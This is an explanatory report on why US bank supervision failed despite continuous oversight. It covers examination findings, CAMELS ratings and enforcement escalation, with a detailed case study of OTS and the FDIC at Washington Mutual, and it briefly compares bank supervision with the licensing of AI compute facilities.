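# Bank supervisory failures despite continuous oversight, from Washington Mutual to Silicon Valley Bank

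## How bank examiners find problems and how they can force a fix

Government examiners supervise individual banks by inspecting their books and practices, recording weaknesses and requiring management to correct them. At the largest US banks, a dedicated team does this all year, which the agencies call continuous supervision. Several large banks have still failed under it, including Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, in September 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. In both cases, examiners had already recorded many of the weaknesses that caused the bank to fail. The puzzle is why officials who knew of a problem and had the power to act on it did not get it fixed in time.

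If governments licensed large compute facilities, the data centers where companies train and run advanced AI models, the licensing agency would face the same problem as bank supervisors. It would have to send in inspectors, record what they found and make unwilling operators act on it.

### Why governments supervise banks

Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the mortgages and bonds a bank buys with it pay back over years. If enough depositors withdraw at once, even a bank whose assets exceed its debts has to sell those assets quickly, and the losses can make it fail. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, which is how runs start. Deposit insurance removes that reason for most people. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank.

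The guarantee also removes insured depositors' reason to check whether the bank is sound. The bank's owners keep the profit if a risky bet succeeds, but much of any large loss falls on the insurance fund, which other banks pay into. A bank's failure also leaves borrowers without their lender and may frighten depositors at other banks. Governments therefore appoint supervisors to monitor banks in the insured depositors' place.

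Regulation, unlike supervision, consists of general rules that bind all banks of a given type, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund do. Supervisors assess banks case by case and rely on judgment. An examiner may decide that a bank's forecasts of withdrawals are careless and tell the bank to improve them, even if it has broken no rule. Nearly all supervision is confidential.

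### Who supervises whom

In the United States, which agencies supervise a bank depends on who chartered it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. State-chartered banks are supervised by their state's banking agency and by a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it has not. The agency with main responsibility for examining a bank is its primary supervisor. The Federal Reserve also oversees the holding companies that own banks. Until 2011, savings institutions, or thrifts, had a separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The Federal Reserve and the State of California supervised Silicon Valley Bank.

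Within the Federal Reserve, a Board in Washington sets policy and twelve regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners. This structure may change under a plan to regroup supervision into five regions, each under one leader, which Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

As insurer of every bank's deposits, the FDIC has back-up powers over banks that another agency supervises. It can examine them and recommend an enforcement action to the primary supervisor. If that agency neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 60 days, FDIC staff can ask the FDIC's own board to impose the action. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General noted in their *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) that the heads of OTS and the OCC sat on that board, so an agency that had declined to act could vote on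 whether the FDIC should act in its place.

### The supervisory cycle

The cycle starts with a risk assessment. At Washington Mutual, OTS staff judged each year how exposed the thrift was to bad loans, interest rate changes, withdrawals, operational breakdowns and several other dangers, and planned the coming examinations.

For the examination itself, OTS had more than 60 work programs, each a set of procedures for one subject, such as construction lending or internal audit. The law required a full on-site examination every year for any thrift with more than $500 million in assets. Under continuous supervision, the OCC spreads the work over the year. Examiners conduct targeted examinations, send the bank a letter after each, and gather the results in an annual report.

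A finding is a weakness that examiners record and communicate to the bank. OTS sorted its findings into criticisms, which required correction and formal follow-up; recommendations, which also required correction but were secondary; and observations, which were advice. The Federal Reserve has two binding grades, the "matter requiring attention" (MRA) and the "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Under its *Standard Terminology for Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings* (2008), an MRIA could be a repeat criticism that had become more important because the bank neglected it. *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* (2013) updated that guidance and applied when Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble.

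The bank then responds. On the OTS form, management stated whether it agreed with the finding, what steps it would take and by what date, and which manager was responsible.

The Federal Reserve says that management must fix the weakness and examiners must then judge whether the fix is adequate. Its policy on how much of the checking examiners should do themselves has changed. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) instructs Federal Reserve staff to rely on the bank's internal auditors where these are effective and have confirmed the fix. It also instructs staff to close a finding once the bank has fixed the deficiency, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, and to issue a new finding if it does not. This spares examiners duplicate work and clears finished items, but it also makes the outcome depend more on a department of the bank under examination.

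The last step is the rating, which sums up the bank's condition and feeds into the next round of planning.

### What counts as a finding since 2026

In the 2008 and 2023 cases, examiners worked under looser standards for issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs) than those now in force. The OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule in August 2026, which took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue an MRA for an imprudent practice only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or if they can reasonably expect it to harm the bank's finances or the insurance fund. They may also issue MRAs for substantive violations of banking law. According to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound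 Practices”* (2026), the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Its examiners must see a significant probability of significant harm.

Examiners record less serious problems as observations, which the bank may ignore. Under the joint rule, they cannot turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank has declined to act on it at several examinations in a row. The bank or the conditions it operates in must have changed.

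Opponents of the rule argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and that examiners would now have to wait. The OCC and FDIC answered that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could have caught the risks at Silicon Valley Bank under the new standard because a considerable rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. Examiners would therefore have been allowed to write the finding, but they may not have felt able to while the bank was still reporting profits.

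### The CAMELS rating

US agencies grade banks on a common scale that dates from 1979 and is called CAMELS, after its six components. Capital adequacy is the size of the owners' cushion against losses, relative to the bank's risks. Asset quality is the likelihood that borrowers will repay. Management covers how well directors and executives run the bank and control its risks. Earnings are the profits that replenish capital. Liquidity is the ability to meet withdrawals and other payments as they fall due. Sensitivity to market risk, which the agencies added in 1996, is how much a move in interest rates or market prices would hurt the bank.

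Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and then give the bank an overall composite grade. The composite is a judgment and not an average. In outline, the five grades have meant the following since 1996:

| Composite | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses that management can and will correct |
| 3 | Some supervisory concern in one or more areas; failure unlikely |
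| 4 | Unsafe or unsound practices or conditions; failure a distinct possibility |
| 5 | Critically deficient; failure highly probable |

The grade is confidential, but other safeguards depend on it. OTS commonly used informal measures for thrifts with a composite grade of 1 or 2. Only once the composite reached 3 or capital fell too low could the FDIC presume a "heightened risk" to its fund and so claim access to another agency's bank. Deposit insurance premiums also depended partly on the grade. A grade that stays too good for too long therefore delays the other safeguards. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General concluded that this had happened at Washington Mutual, IndyMac and a number of other institutions, where ratings reflected current financial performance and stayed favorable until loan losses appeared.

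The agencies are now reconsidering how much the management score should count. Examiners have had to give it "special consideration" in the composite, and a review of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that it had more influence than any other component. In May, the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies set common standards, proposed dropping that instruction. Under the proposal, weak risk management would generally justify a management score of 3 or worse only where it creates material financial risk. The proposal would also remove a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors examiners weigh. The council argues that ratings should track threats to solvency more closely than faults in paperwork. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objects that the change would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future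 trouble. The experience of 2008 supports this objection, since ratings lowered only after losses appeared came too late to be useful.

### The ladder of measures

When a bank does not correct a finding, or its condition worsens, supervisors can escalate, which means moving to a stronger measure. Informal actions are written commitments that no court will enforce, while formal actions have legal force and are usually public. The table combines the informal measures OTS had with the escalation steps in the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026). Other agencies' steps differ in detail.

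| Measure | Who decides | Public? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comment or observation | Examiners | No | No; the bank may decline |
| Finding (MRA or MRIA) | Examiners | No | The bank must correct it, but the finding is not itself a court-enforceable order |
| Board resolution | The bank's directors, at the supervisor's demand | No | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The agency drafts it, the directors sign | No | No, though a breach helps justify formal action |
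| Written agreement (the OCC's "formal agreement") | An agency official and the directors sign | Yes | By fines, but not through the federal courts |
| Cease and desist order | The agency, after a hearing or with the directors' consent | Yes | By fines and in federal court |
| Removal of managers | The agency, by a directive to a bank short of capital | Yes | In federal court |
| Receivership | Usually the agency that chartered the bank | Yes | The owners lose control at once |

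OCC policy is to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and to give the bank a chance to fix the problem before each escalation. Staff may skip steps, however, and should escalate faster at large or complex banks. They weigh management's willingness and ability to correct the problem. OTS guidelines listed similar considerations, including the harm done or threatened, the thrift's past record and its current rating.

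Harbor Bank, an invented national bank, has put a third of its loans into office buildings. In January of the first year, examiners review its loan files and find that many property appraisals are years out of date, so the bank cannot tell how much a fall in office prices would cost it. They raise this with the head of lending during the visit and send an MRA in April. Management agrees and promises new appraisals by December.

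The next examination begins in January of the second year, and half the appraisals are still missing. The examiners recommend a memorandum of understanding. The OCC aims to present a proposed action to a bank within 180 days of the start of the related examination, which here means early July, and to have the directors sign it 30 days later. The memorandum requires an action plan, which Harbor Bank takes two months to write. The OCC allows about 30 days to review the plan and another 90 for a first check on progress.

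By then it is February of the third year. Office prices have dropped, the appraisals are still incomplete, and the examiners conclude that serious losses are likely. They can now call the practice "unsafe or unsound", which is a legal ground for a cease and desist order. (Under the 2026 rule, failure to correct an MRA is not enough by itself.) The proposal takes another 180 days and signatures take 30, so the bank comes under a consent order (a cease and desist order that directors accept voluntarily) in early September. About 29 months have passed since the MRA, even though the OCC met all its deadlines. The public learns of the problem only now, because the rules generally bar banks from disclosing informal actions.

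If the directors had refused to sign, the OCC would have had to file charges and argue its case before an administrative law judge, and the bank could have appealed the final decision. In an emergency, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately.

If Harbor Bank's losses keep growing and its capital ratios fall below fixed levels, the prompt corrective action rule of 1991 imposes set restrictions, and the OCC can direct the bank to dismiss directors or officers. If tangible equity, roughly the owners' capital minus intangible items such as goodwill, falls to 2 percent or less, the OCC can close the bank and appoint the FDIC as receiver to sell it or wind it up. The OCC can also appoint a receiver if the bank willfully violates a cease and desist order.

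### Forbearance and three kinds of failure

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to use, or to postpone, a measure that the bank's condition warrants. Slowness alone is not forbearance, and Harbor Bank's examiners kept to their timetable. It would have been forbearance if they had agreed in the second year that the bank deserved a memorandum but had not pursued one because profits were good. The choice can be defensible, since some weak banks recover and closing one is expensive. If the bank does not recover, the delay usually makes its failure more expensive.

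Supervision can fail at three points, and each calls for a different remedy. First, examiners may miss a problem, as they would have if nobody had opened the appraisal files. More staff, better data or different expertise might help. Second, examiners may see the problem but not escalate it, so the MRA stays open from year to year. More examiners would then mostly produce more findings, so the remedy has to be deadlines, rules that force a decision, or a change to whatever made officials reluctant to escalate. Third, supervisors may escalate without effect because the order comes too late, requires the wrong thing or is beyond management's ability to carry out.

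Some real cases fall between finding a problem and missing it, as when an examiner records a weakness but badly underrates how serious it is.

### How the public learns what examiners knew

Because findings and ratings are secret, most evidence about them comes from reviews after a failure. Inspectors general, who are independent auditors inside federal agencies, write many of these reviews. When Washington Mutual failed, the law required such a review if a failure cost the insurance fund $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets. (Congress has since raised the dollar figure to $50 million.) Washington Mutual cost the fund nothing, because JPMorgan Chase bought it, but the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC chose to investigate anyway. Their staff read OTS files from 2003 through 2008 and interviewed examiners and officials to find out when OTS first identified the problems,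 how serious they were, and what OTS did to get them corrected.

Agencies also review their own supervision. Within days of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, the Federal Reserve assigned a review to staff who had not supervised the bank and gave them full access to records and internal messages. It later released much supervisory material that it normally keeps confidential. The Federal Reserve (2023) cautioned that its staff wrote with hindsight and had less than seven weeks.

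Hindsight is a problem for every review of a bank failure, because investigators seldom examine banks that survived with similar weaknesses. Open findings are common. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the eight largest and most complex US banking groups had 121 MRAs and MRIAs outstanding at the end of 2025, an average of about 15 each. A large number of open findings is therefore weak evidence that supervisors should have expected a particular bank to fail. The content of the findings, how long they stayed open and what supervisors did next matter more.

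## Washington Mutual, 2003 to 2008: 545 findings and no timely order

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank founded in 1889, was the largest thrift OTS supervised. From 2003 to 2008, OTS examiners recorded 545 findings about the safety of its business, many of them about the careless home lending that later brought it down. OTS took no enforcement action over that lending until March 2008, six months before it closed the bank, and never issued a formal order about it.

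Two investigations drew on the agencies' own files. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General carried out the 2010 joint evaluation. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, contains a hearing record and internal emails from OTS, the FDIC and the bank.

### The move into riskier loans

According to the inspectors general, Washington Mutual's managers decided in 2005 to make fewer traditional fixed-rate home loans and more high-risk ones. They expected higher profits and wanted to compete with Countrywide, another large mortgage lender. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' April 2011 staff report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, dates the strategy from 2004. OTS knew about the plan early because it required the bank's directors to approve it in January 2005.

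In April 2006, managers showed the board how much the bank expected to gain from selling each kind of loan. On a $200,000 loan, those margins come to about $380 for a fixed-rate mortgage, $2,180 for an option adjustable-rate mortgage and $3,000 for a subprime loan, which the bank defined as a loan to a borrower with a credit score below 620.

An option adjustable-rate mortgage, or option ARM, let the borrower choose what to pay each month: interest plus some of the principal, interest alone, or a smaller minimum. The bank calculated the minimum from an introductory rate that usually lasted one month. After that the minimum no longer covered the interest, and the bank added the shortfall to the debt. On a 30-year loan of $300,000 with an introductory rate of 1 percent and a market rate of 7 percent, the minimum payment is about $965 a month. Interest after the first month is about $1,750,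 so the debt grows by roughly $785 a month. After five years, or sooner if the debt had grown too far, the bank recalculated the payment from the market rate and the larger debt. The bank projected that payments would then rise by 60 percent on average.

At the end of 2007, the bank held about $59 billion of option ARMs, 47 percent of the home loans on its books. By value, 84 percent of these loans had growing balances. Accounting rules let the bank count the unpaid interest as income as long as it reasonably expected to collect it, so part of the profit that reassured supervisors was money that borrowers had not yet paid. In 2007 this interest came to $1.42 billion, or 7 percent of the bank's interest income.

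On a stated-income loan, the borrower wrote an income on the application and the bank did not ask for proof. These loans made up about half of the bank's subprime loans, 73 percent of its option ARMs and 90 percent of its home equity loans.

Outside brokers and other lenders supplied between 48 and 70 percent of the bank's home loans from 2003 to 2007. These loans cost the bank $1,809 each to close, compared with $5,273 for a loan made by its own staff. But the bank had less control over them, because in 2007 it had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 brokers. An internal inquiry also found signs of fraud in loans made by the bank's own staff, including 58 percent of the loans at one of its most productive offices and 83 percent at another.

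The bank sold most of its loans to investors, which partly reassured OTS. "We were satisfied that the loans were originated for sale," one examiner wrote in 2008. When investors stopped buying in the summer of 2007, the bank had to keep loans it had meant to sell and moved most of them onto its own books at a loss.

### Hours, findings and ratings

OTS spent a great deal of staff time on Washington Mutual. The table combines the inspectors general's figures for each examination. The hours include work on information technology and consumer compliance, but the findings cover only safety and soundness.

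| Examination | Hours | Findings memoranda | Findings | Of which criticisms | Composite rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 46 | 148 | 25 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 36 | 116 | 11 | 2 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 38 | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 17 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 25 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 (began September 2007) | 31,273 | 31 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 |
| Total | 163,786 | 193 | 545 | 67 | |

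The hours for 2007 equal more than 15 people working full time for a year, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010). OTS had also rated the bank 2, or fundamentally sound, in 2001 and 2002, so its composite rating did not change for seven years.

Criticisms, the only grade of finding that required formal follow-up, fell from 25 in 2003 to 1 in 2007, although the bank was taking on more risk. Some of the decline may reflect real progress, since OTS judged in 2006 and 2007 that the bank had improved its underwriting of ordinary home loans, the work of deciding whether borrowers can repay. But the bank could also bargain over grades. In May 2006, a bank employee reported that a colleague had got OTS "to see the light" and reduce a finding on home loan underwriting to a recommendation. A drop in serious findings is therefore weak evidence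 that a bank is getting safer.

From 2005 through 2007, while OTS kept repeating its findings on underwriting, Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans.

### Warnings, promises and missed chances

In 2004, examiners called the bank's underwriting of home loans less than satisfactory. They found critical errors in as many as 57 percent of the loans in some samples from 2003. They blamed a sales culture focused on market share, very high lending volumes and a complicated set of separate lending systems. In August 2005, they warned that these deficiencies could erode the quality of the bank's loans, and that the current market was "masking potentially higher credit risk." Examiners therefore understood at the time why the loans still looked healthy, though they could not know when the market would turn.

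OTS closed findings based on the bank's promises. In 2004, examiners reported that the bank paid its loan officers for loan volume but not for quality. The bank designed a better pay plan, and OTS closed the finding. In 2005, examiners found that the bank had not introduced the plan as designed, and they raised the matter again. In 2008, the bank's own staff investigated fraud at one of its leading loan offices and faulted pay incentives that still put speed before quality.

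OTS also had leverage because Washington Mutual's parent company needed the agency's approval to move its subprime lender, Long Beach Mortgage, into the bank. In June 2005, OTS staff wrote that the bank should first resolve every concern about Long Beach. OTS nevertheless allowed the move, which took effect in March 2006, on the strength of commitments and some progress. In January of that year, the examiner in charge, Lawrence Carter, had written to his superior that OTS seemed to have to "rely on our relationship" with the bank to keep poor lending from growing. By June 2006, OTS staff were noting the same type of concerns as before. OTS could have withheld approval until the bank fixed the problems, which is easier than winning an enforcement case afterwards.

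In 2007, examiners told management to correct subprime underwriting promptly or face stronger action. OTS took no such action. The bank stopped subprime lending in the last quarter of the year, after the market for those loans had collapsed.

OTS may also have had legal grounds for a cease and desist order. In 2007, one of its policy officials wrote that all the agencies considered it unsafe and unsound to lend without figures for the borrower's income or assets. According to another OTS email, from that May, Washington Mutual made many loans without documentation. OTS's West Region, which supervised the bank, rejected the policy official's analysis and called him a "Lone Ranger."

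OTS issued one order to Washington Mutual before the bank's last year, a cease and desist order on October 17, 2007, over weak controls against money laundering. It also fined the bank for violating flood insurance rules. In both areas the law set specific duties, and examiners could point to a breach. Acting on weak underwriting required a judgment about future losses, which may be why OTS hesitated to do so.

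### Why the rating stayed at 2

The inspectors general asked OTS examiners why they had not lowered the score for asset quality. The examiners agreed that underwriting and risk management had been less than satisfactory. But the bank was making money and borrowers were paying, so they thought a downgrade would have been hard to justify.

OTS's own guidance ruled out this reasoning. Under its examination handbook, a thrift with high exposure to credit risk could not satisfy examiners merely by showing that its loans were profitable or that it had avoided significant recent losses. The rule made sense at Washington Mutual because a borrower who paid only the minimum on an option ARM was up to date even as the debt grew, so a clean payment record showed little about whether the borrower could afford the full payment.

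Examiners have little reason to confront a profitable bank if they expect no support from their superiors. In a September 2005 email, Carter had written that OTS found it hard to justify "much more than constantly nagging" because the bank's faults had not yet cost it much. In another email that autumn, an OTS employee defended the handbook's numerical standards for underwriting errors as the only ones examiners had, and asked the agency to clarify if it now wanted to tolerate fewer errors.

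OTS could have lowered the management score instead. The FDIC's inspector general, Jon Rymer, told the Senate hearing that examiners sometimes find it hard to mark down asset quality while a bank is profitable and few loans are in default. He saw no such obstacle to marking down managers who had failed to build adequate controls, and he thought OTS should have lowered the management score much earlier. OTS kept it at 2 until June 2008. The FFIEC's 2026 proposal on management scores would make Rymer's approach harder to follow.

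### How the bank kept track of its own findings

OTS relied largely on Washington Mutual to record which findings it had fixed. The bank logged them in a database called the Enterprise Risk Issue Control System. At each examination, OTS staff divided the bank's status reports among themselves by subject, checked the entries for accuracy and signed off. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General reviewed eight of these reports and found examiners' sign-off on only three, and only for certain findings.

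The inspectors general then listed 39 criticisms that still appeared to be open and asked OTS what had become of them. OTS replied that 16 of them, all from 2008, remained unresolved when the bank failed. For 8, it cited examination reports or other documents as proof that it had closed them. For another 8, its proof was handwritten notes on the bank's own status reports. For the remaining 7, OTS either had no evidence or explained that a newer memorandum on a recurring problem had replaced the old finding. It took OTS considerable time and effort to establish even this much. (Senator Tom Coburn told the hearing that 41 percent of all 545 findings were outstanding at the failure, but the 41 percent refers to the 16 criticisms out of 39.)

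Replacing old findings with new ones makes a long-standing problem look recent. The bank marked 18 percent of the criticisms from 2003 to 2006 as repeats in its records. In 2006 it stopped marking repeats, so its database no longer showed how often it had failed to fix the same problem.

The bank also gained time by changing managers. When OTS reported serious findings in a unit, the bank often replaced its manager and then asked OTS to let the new one carry out a plan. By May 2007, the compliance department was under its ninth leader since 2000.

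Washington Mutual was the only thrift that OTS monitored through the thrift's own system, according to information the Treasury's inspector general later gave the subcommittee. In October 2007, OTS added a follow-up function to its internal examination database and used it for the other thrifts. OTS said only that it made the exception for "a variety of reasons." The function came so late that leaving Washington Mutual out probably changed little. A separate record from 2003 onward might have mattered more, because examiners could have used it to show their superiors a list of broken promises. Still, the yearly examination reports repeated the main problems, so poor tracking alone cannot explain why senior officials did not act.

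### From the first downgrade to the closure

Washington Mutual lost about $1 billion in each of the last quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2008. On February 27, 2008, OTS lowered the bank's composite rating from 2 to 3 and required its directors to pass a resolution committing them to improvements.

The bank wrote the resolution itself, and on March 13 its regulatory relations officer sent a draft to Darrel Dochow, director of OTS's West Region. The plan behind the draft was a four-page slide presentation in which every improvement depended on selling the bank or raising $3 billion to $4 billion of capital. The plan dealt with the bank's short-term need for cash and left out the underwriting and control problems that examiners had raised for years. Two of OTS's regional managers objected that the resolution required no specific corrections from a bank that had not kept its past promises.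 Dochow approved the bank's version anyway, and the board passed it on March 17.

In April, private investors put $7 billion into the parent company, which passed $3 billion to the bank that month and another $2 billion in July. The bank still lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter. In June, the director of OTS, John Reich, told the bank's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, that OTS intended to issue a memorandum of understanding. Killinger pressed for delay and stressed what the bank had already done. In a July email exchange with the bank, an OTS official wrote that an outsider would probably be surprised that no memorandum was in place yet.

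IndyMac failed that same month, and Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew about $9 billion. On August 1, OTS sent the bank its draft memorandum, which an OTS employee had described in July as "another example of a benign supervisory document." The draft would require the bank to correct every finding from the latest examination by a set date, prepare a plan for raising capital, and hire a consultant to review its risk management, underwriting, management and board. Within days the bank asked OTS to drop the review of the board. OTS agreed, although its examiners had found the board's performance weak for many years and the directors had admitted in a self-assessment that they did not fully understand the bank's risks.

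The two sides had informally settled the terms by August 25, but OTS did not sign until September 7, when the bank also changed its chief executive. On September 15, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Over the next eight days, Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew a net $16.7 billion. OTS lowered the composite rating to 4 on September 18. On September 25 it closed the bank, 18 days after signing the first enforcement document that required the bank to correct its lending. The prompt corrective action rule had never forced OTS to act, because the bank's capital ratios stayed in the "well capitalized" category until it closed.

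### The FDIC's limited access

The FDIC had the most money at stake. It estimated in 2008 that liquidating Washington Mutual would cost the insurance fund about $41.5 billion, and the fund then held about $45 billion.

Until the end of 2004, the FDIC was a primary supervisor of a smaller bank in Washington Mutual's group, and its examiners worked well with OTS examiners. The FDIC lost that role when the group merged the smaller bank into Washington Mutual on January 1, 2005. The FDIC kept one full-time examiner assigned to Washington Mutual. To send more, it had to invoke its back-up examination power under a 2002 interagency agreement.

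Until 2008, Washington Mutual's rating and capital kept it from counting as a "heightened risk," so to get access the FDIC had to show that the bank's condition was deteriorating materially or that other adverse developments might soon put it in trouble. OTS, the primary supervisor, decided whether the FDIC had made its case. The inspectors general called the logic circular, because the FDIC had to demonstrate a high risk to get the information it needed to determine the risk. OTS staff read the condition about deterioration as also requiring a composite rating of 3. Because OTS set the rating, it could deny the FDIC access as long as it rated the bank a 2.

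The FDIC asked for back-up access every year from 2005 to 2008:

- In 2005, OTS granted the request but barred the FDIC from reviewing Long Beach, which then belonged to the parent company and not to the bank.
- In January 2006, an OTS manager passed on a new instruction: "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." OTS refused the FDIC's request on September 1. It relented on November 10, after the dispute had reached both headquarters, but let the FDIC's examiner work at the bank only while the OTS team was there.
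- In 2007, OTS granted access but kept the FDIC from reading home loan files, which it regarded as examination work and not as the assessment of insurance risk.
- In 2008, OTS granted the request while complaining that nine FDIC examiners were a lot.

OTS's position had some support in the agreement, which obliged the FDIC to rely on the primary supervisor's work as far as possible so that banks would not face two sets of examiners. In 2006 OTS pointed out that the FDIC had not disputed any of its findings. The FDIC answered that the agreement did not require a disagreement before it could examine the bank, and that the bank's size was reason enough.

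The loan files mattered because the FDIC doubted that OTS examiners had read enough of them. The FDIC also wanted to know whether the bank was following the October 2006 guidance on nontraditional mortgages, issued by all the federal bank agencies. Before the guidance, OTS had argued against strict limits, using figures that Washington Mutual supplied. Afterwards, it gave its thrifts extra time to comply. The bank had calculated that compliance would cut its loan volume by a third, and its chief risk officer favored waiting until the bank had to act.

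### What the FDIC did with what it knew

The FDIC graded large banks on its own scale, from A (low risk to the insurance fund) to E (serious concern). In mid-2005, its examiner wrote that Washington Mutual's risky loans and weak underwriting could cause it stress in a downturn. The FDIC's grades for the bank worsened well before those of OTS, but under the insurance rules they did not affect the bank's premiums.

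| Period | FDIC's internal grade | OTS composite | Premium category | Premiums paid per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to January 2004 | B | 2 | Best | None |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | B/C | 2 | Best | None |
| June to December 2007 | C | 2 | Best | None |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | Second best of four | $9.1 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | Second best of four | $42.2 million |

Through 2006, the law as the FDIC applied it barred premiums for any bank in the best category, because the insurance fund had reached its target size. From 2007, the FDIC assessed Washington Mutual about $216 million, but the bank paid only $51 million because Congress had granted earlier contributors to the fund a one-time credit. Even without the credit, the move to the second category would have cost the bank little, since it raised the rate from between 5 and 7 cents to 10 cents per $100 of deposits.

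The FDIC did not challenge the composite rating of 2 in any of these years. Its staff thought the rating was right because the risks had not yet turned into losses, and they told the inspectors general that nobody could have predicted the mortgage market's sudden collapse. This counts against the view that better access would have changed the outcome, since the FDIC obtained some information through its back-up examinations and still drew the same conclusion as OTS for three years.

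The FDIC changed its mind in 2008. After Countrywide nearly collapsed in 2007, FDIC chairman Sheila Bair had asked her staff to model how much capital a bank would need to survive future losses, much as a private buyer would calculate it. The model indicated that Washington Mutual needed another $5 billion. FDIC staff first objected to OTS's plan to keep the composite rating at 3 in May 2008, and on August 11 they argued in writing for a 4. OTS thought the model rested on faulty assumptions and that the bank had enough capital after the July contribution. FDIC staff complained that OTS had reached its view on capital without examining the bank's forecasts closely enough.

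The agencies were soon arguing about procedure. In August, an OTS official wrote to the FDIC that the FDIC had "no role" until OTS ruled on the bank's solvency, although the law let the FDIC examine and discipline an insured bank well before that point. On September 8, the FDIC's head of supervision asked for a meeting within days. OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices should finish their own exchange first. On September 10, the FDIC told the bank's new chief executive directly that it planned to rate the bank 4, and OTS agreed to that rating eight days later.

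The FDIC could also have tried to use its back-up enforcement power. If it had started in early July, OTS's 60 days to respond would have ended in early September, about three weeks before the bank closed. The FDIC's board, which included the director of OTS, would still have had to vote. The law allowed a faster route in an emergency, but that also required the board's approval. Officials briefly considered enforcement but left the timing to OTS, because they decided it would be easier to persuade OTS to lower the bank's rating to 4, which under OTS policy created a strong presumption in favor of formal action.

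### Fees, "constituents" and OTS's defense

OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. Washington Mutual paid more than $30 million a year from 2003 through 2008, between 12 and 15 percent of those fees. In May 2007, Reich told his staff that Killinger wanted to have lunch and added, "He's my largest constituent assetwise." An FDIC employee wrote in April 2008 that OTS at all levels was "very aware of the political clout of WAMU within their agency."

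Two of the bank's former risk officers also found OTS lenient. Jim Vanasek testified that he could not explain why senior officials at the agencies had not taken a tougher tone despite so many negative findings, and he suspected tolerance or political influence. His successor, Ron Cathcart, called OTS more light-handed than the supervisors he was used to.

The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summed up the subcommittee's charge as regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to promote the interests of the firms it supervises. The emails support the charge as far as officials' attitudes go, and Dochow deferred to the bank in practice when he approved its own resolution. But no published email shows an official sparing the bank to protect OTS's income.

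Other evidence suggests that fees were at most part of the reason. The FDIC earned no fees from supervising Washington Mutual after 2004 and collected no premiums from it until 2008, yet it also accepted the composite rating of 2. Thorson reported that his office had reviewed 18 failed institutions, some under OTS and some under the OCC. He said both agencies had repeatedly spotted early warning signs and not acted on them soon enough. At the hearing he mentioned fees and examiners growing too close to a bank over the years as possible causes, but said he did not know. Rymer's experience was somewhat different. His office had completed 56 reviews of failed banks and found enforcement actions in many of them.

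In June 2006, an OTS examiner wrote that the bank was making good progress at a pace that seemed reasonable for its size and complexity, and that the few negative findings did not outweigh this. That is a fair defense for a single year's findings, but it is weaker when the same findings recur, and by 2006 examiners had been criticizing home loan underwriting for at least three years. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the bank had promised corrections and failed to make them, and that OTS did not enforce them until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

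John Bowman, the acting director of OTS in 2010, pointed out in his reply to the inspectors general that the closure came during an economic downturn and cost the insurance fund nothing. The fund avoided a loss because JPMorgan Chase was willing to buy the bank for $1.89 billion in a week of panic, a sale OTS could not have counted on.

### Whether earlier action would have helped

The inspectors general conceded that they could only speculate about whether earlier and stronger enforcement would have saved Washington Mutual. But they argued that forceful action in 2006 or 2007 might have pushed the bank to correct its weaknesses and limit its losses. They also thought that loan losses would eventually have exhausted its capital even without a run. Early in 2008, the bank's managers expected to lose between $12 billion and $19 billion on home loans.

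An order in 2005 or 2006 could have changed how the bank made new loans, and so reduced the number of bad loans it held when the market froze. By the time OTS signed the memorandum in September 2008, the bank had already given up subprime lending and stopped taking loans from brokers, so there was little left for an enforcement action to prevent. An early order would have been public and might have alarmed depositors, but the bank was profitable in those years and would have been far better able to withstand the news than it was in 2008.

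### The abolition of OTS

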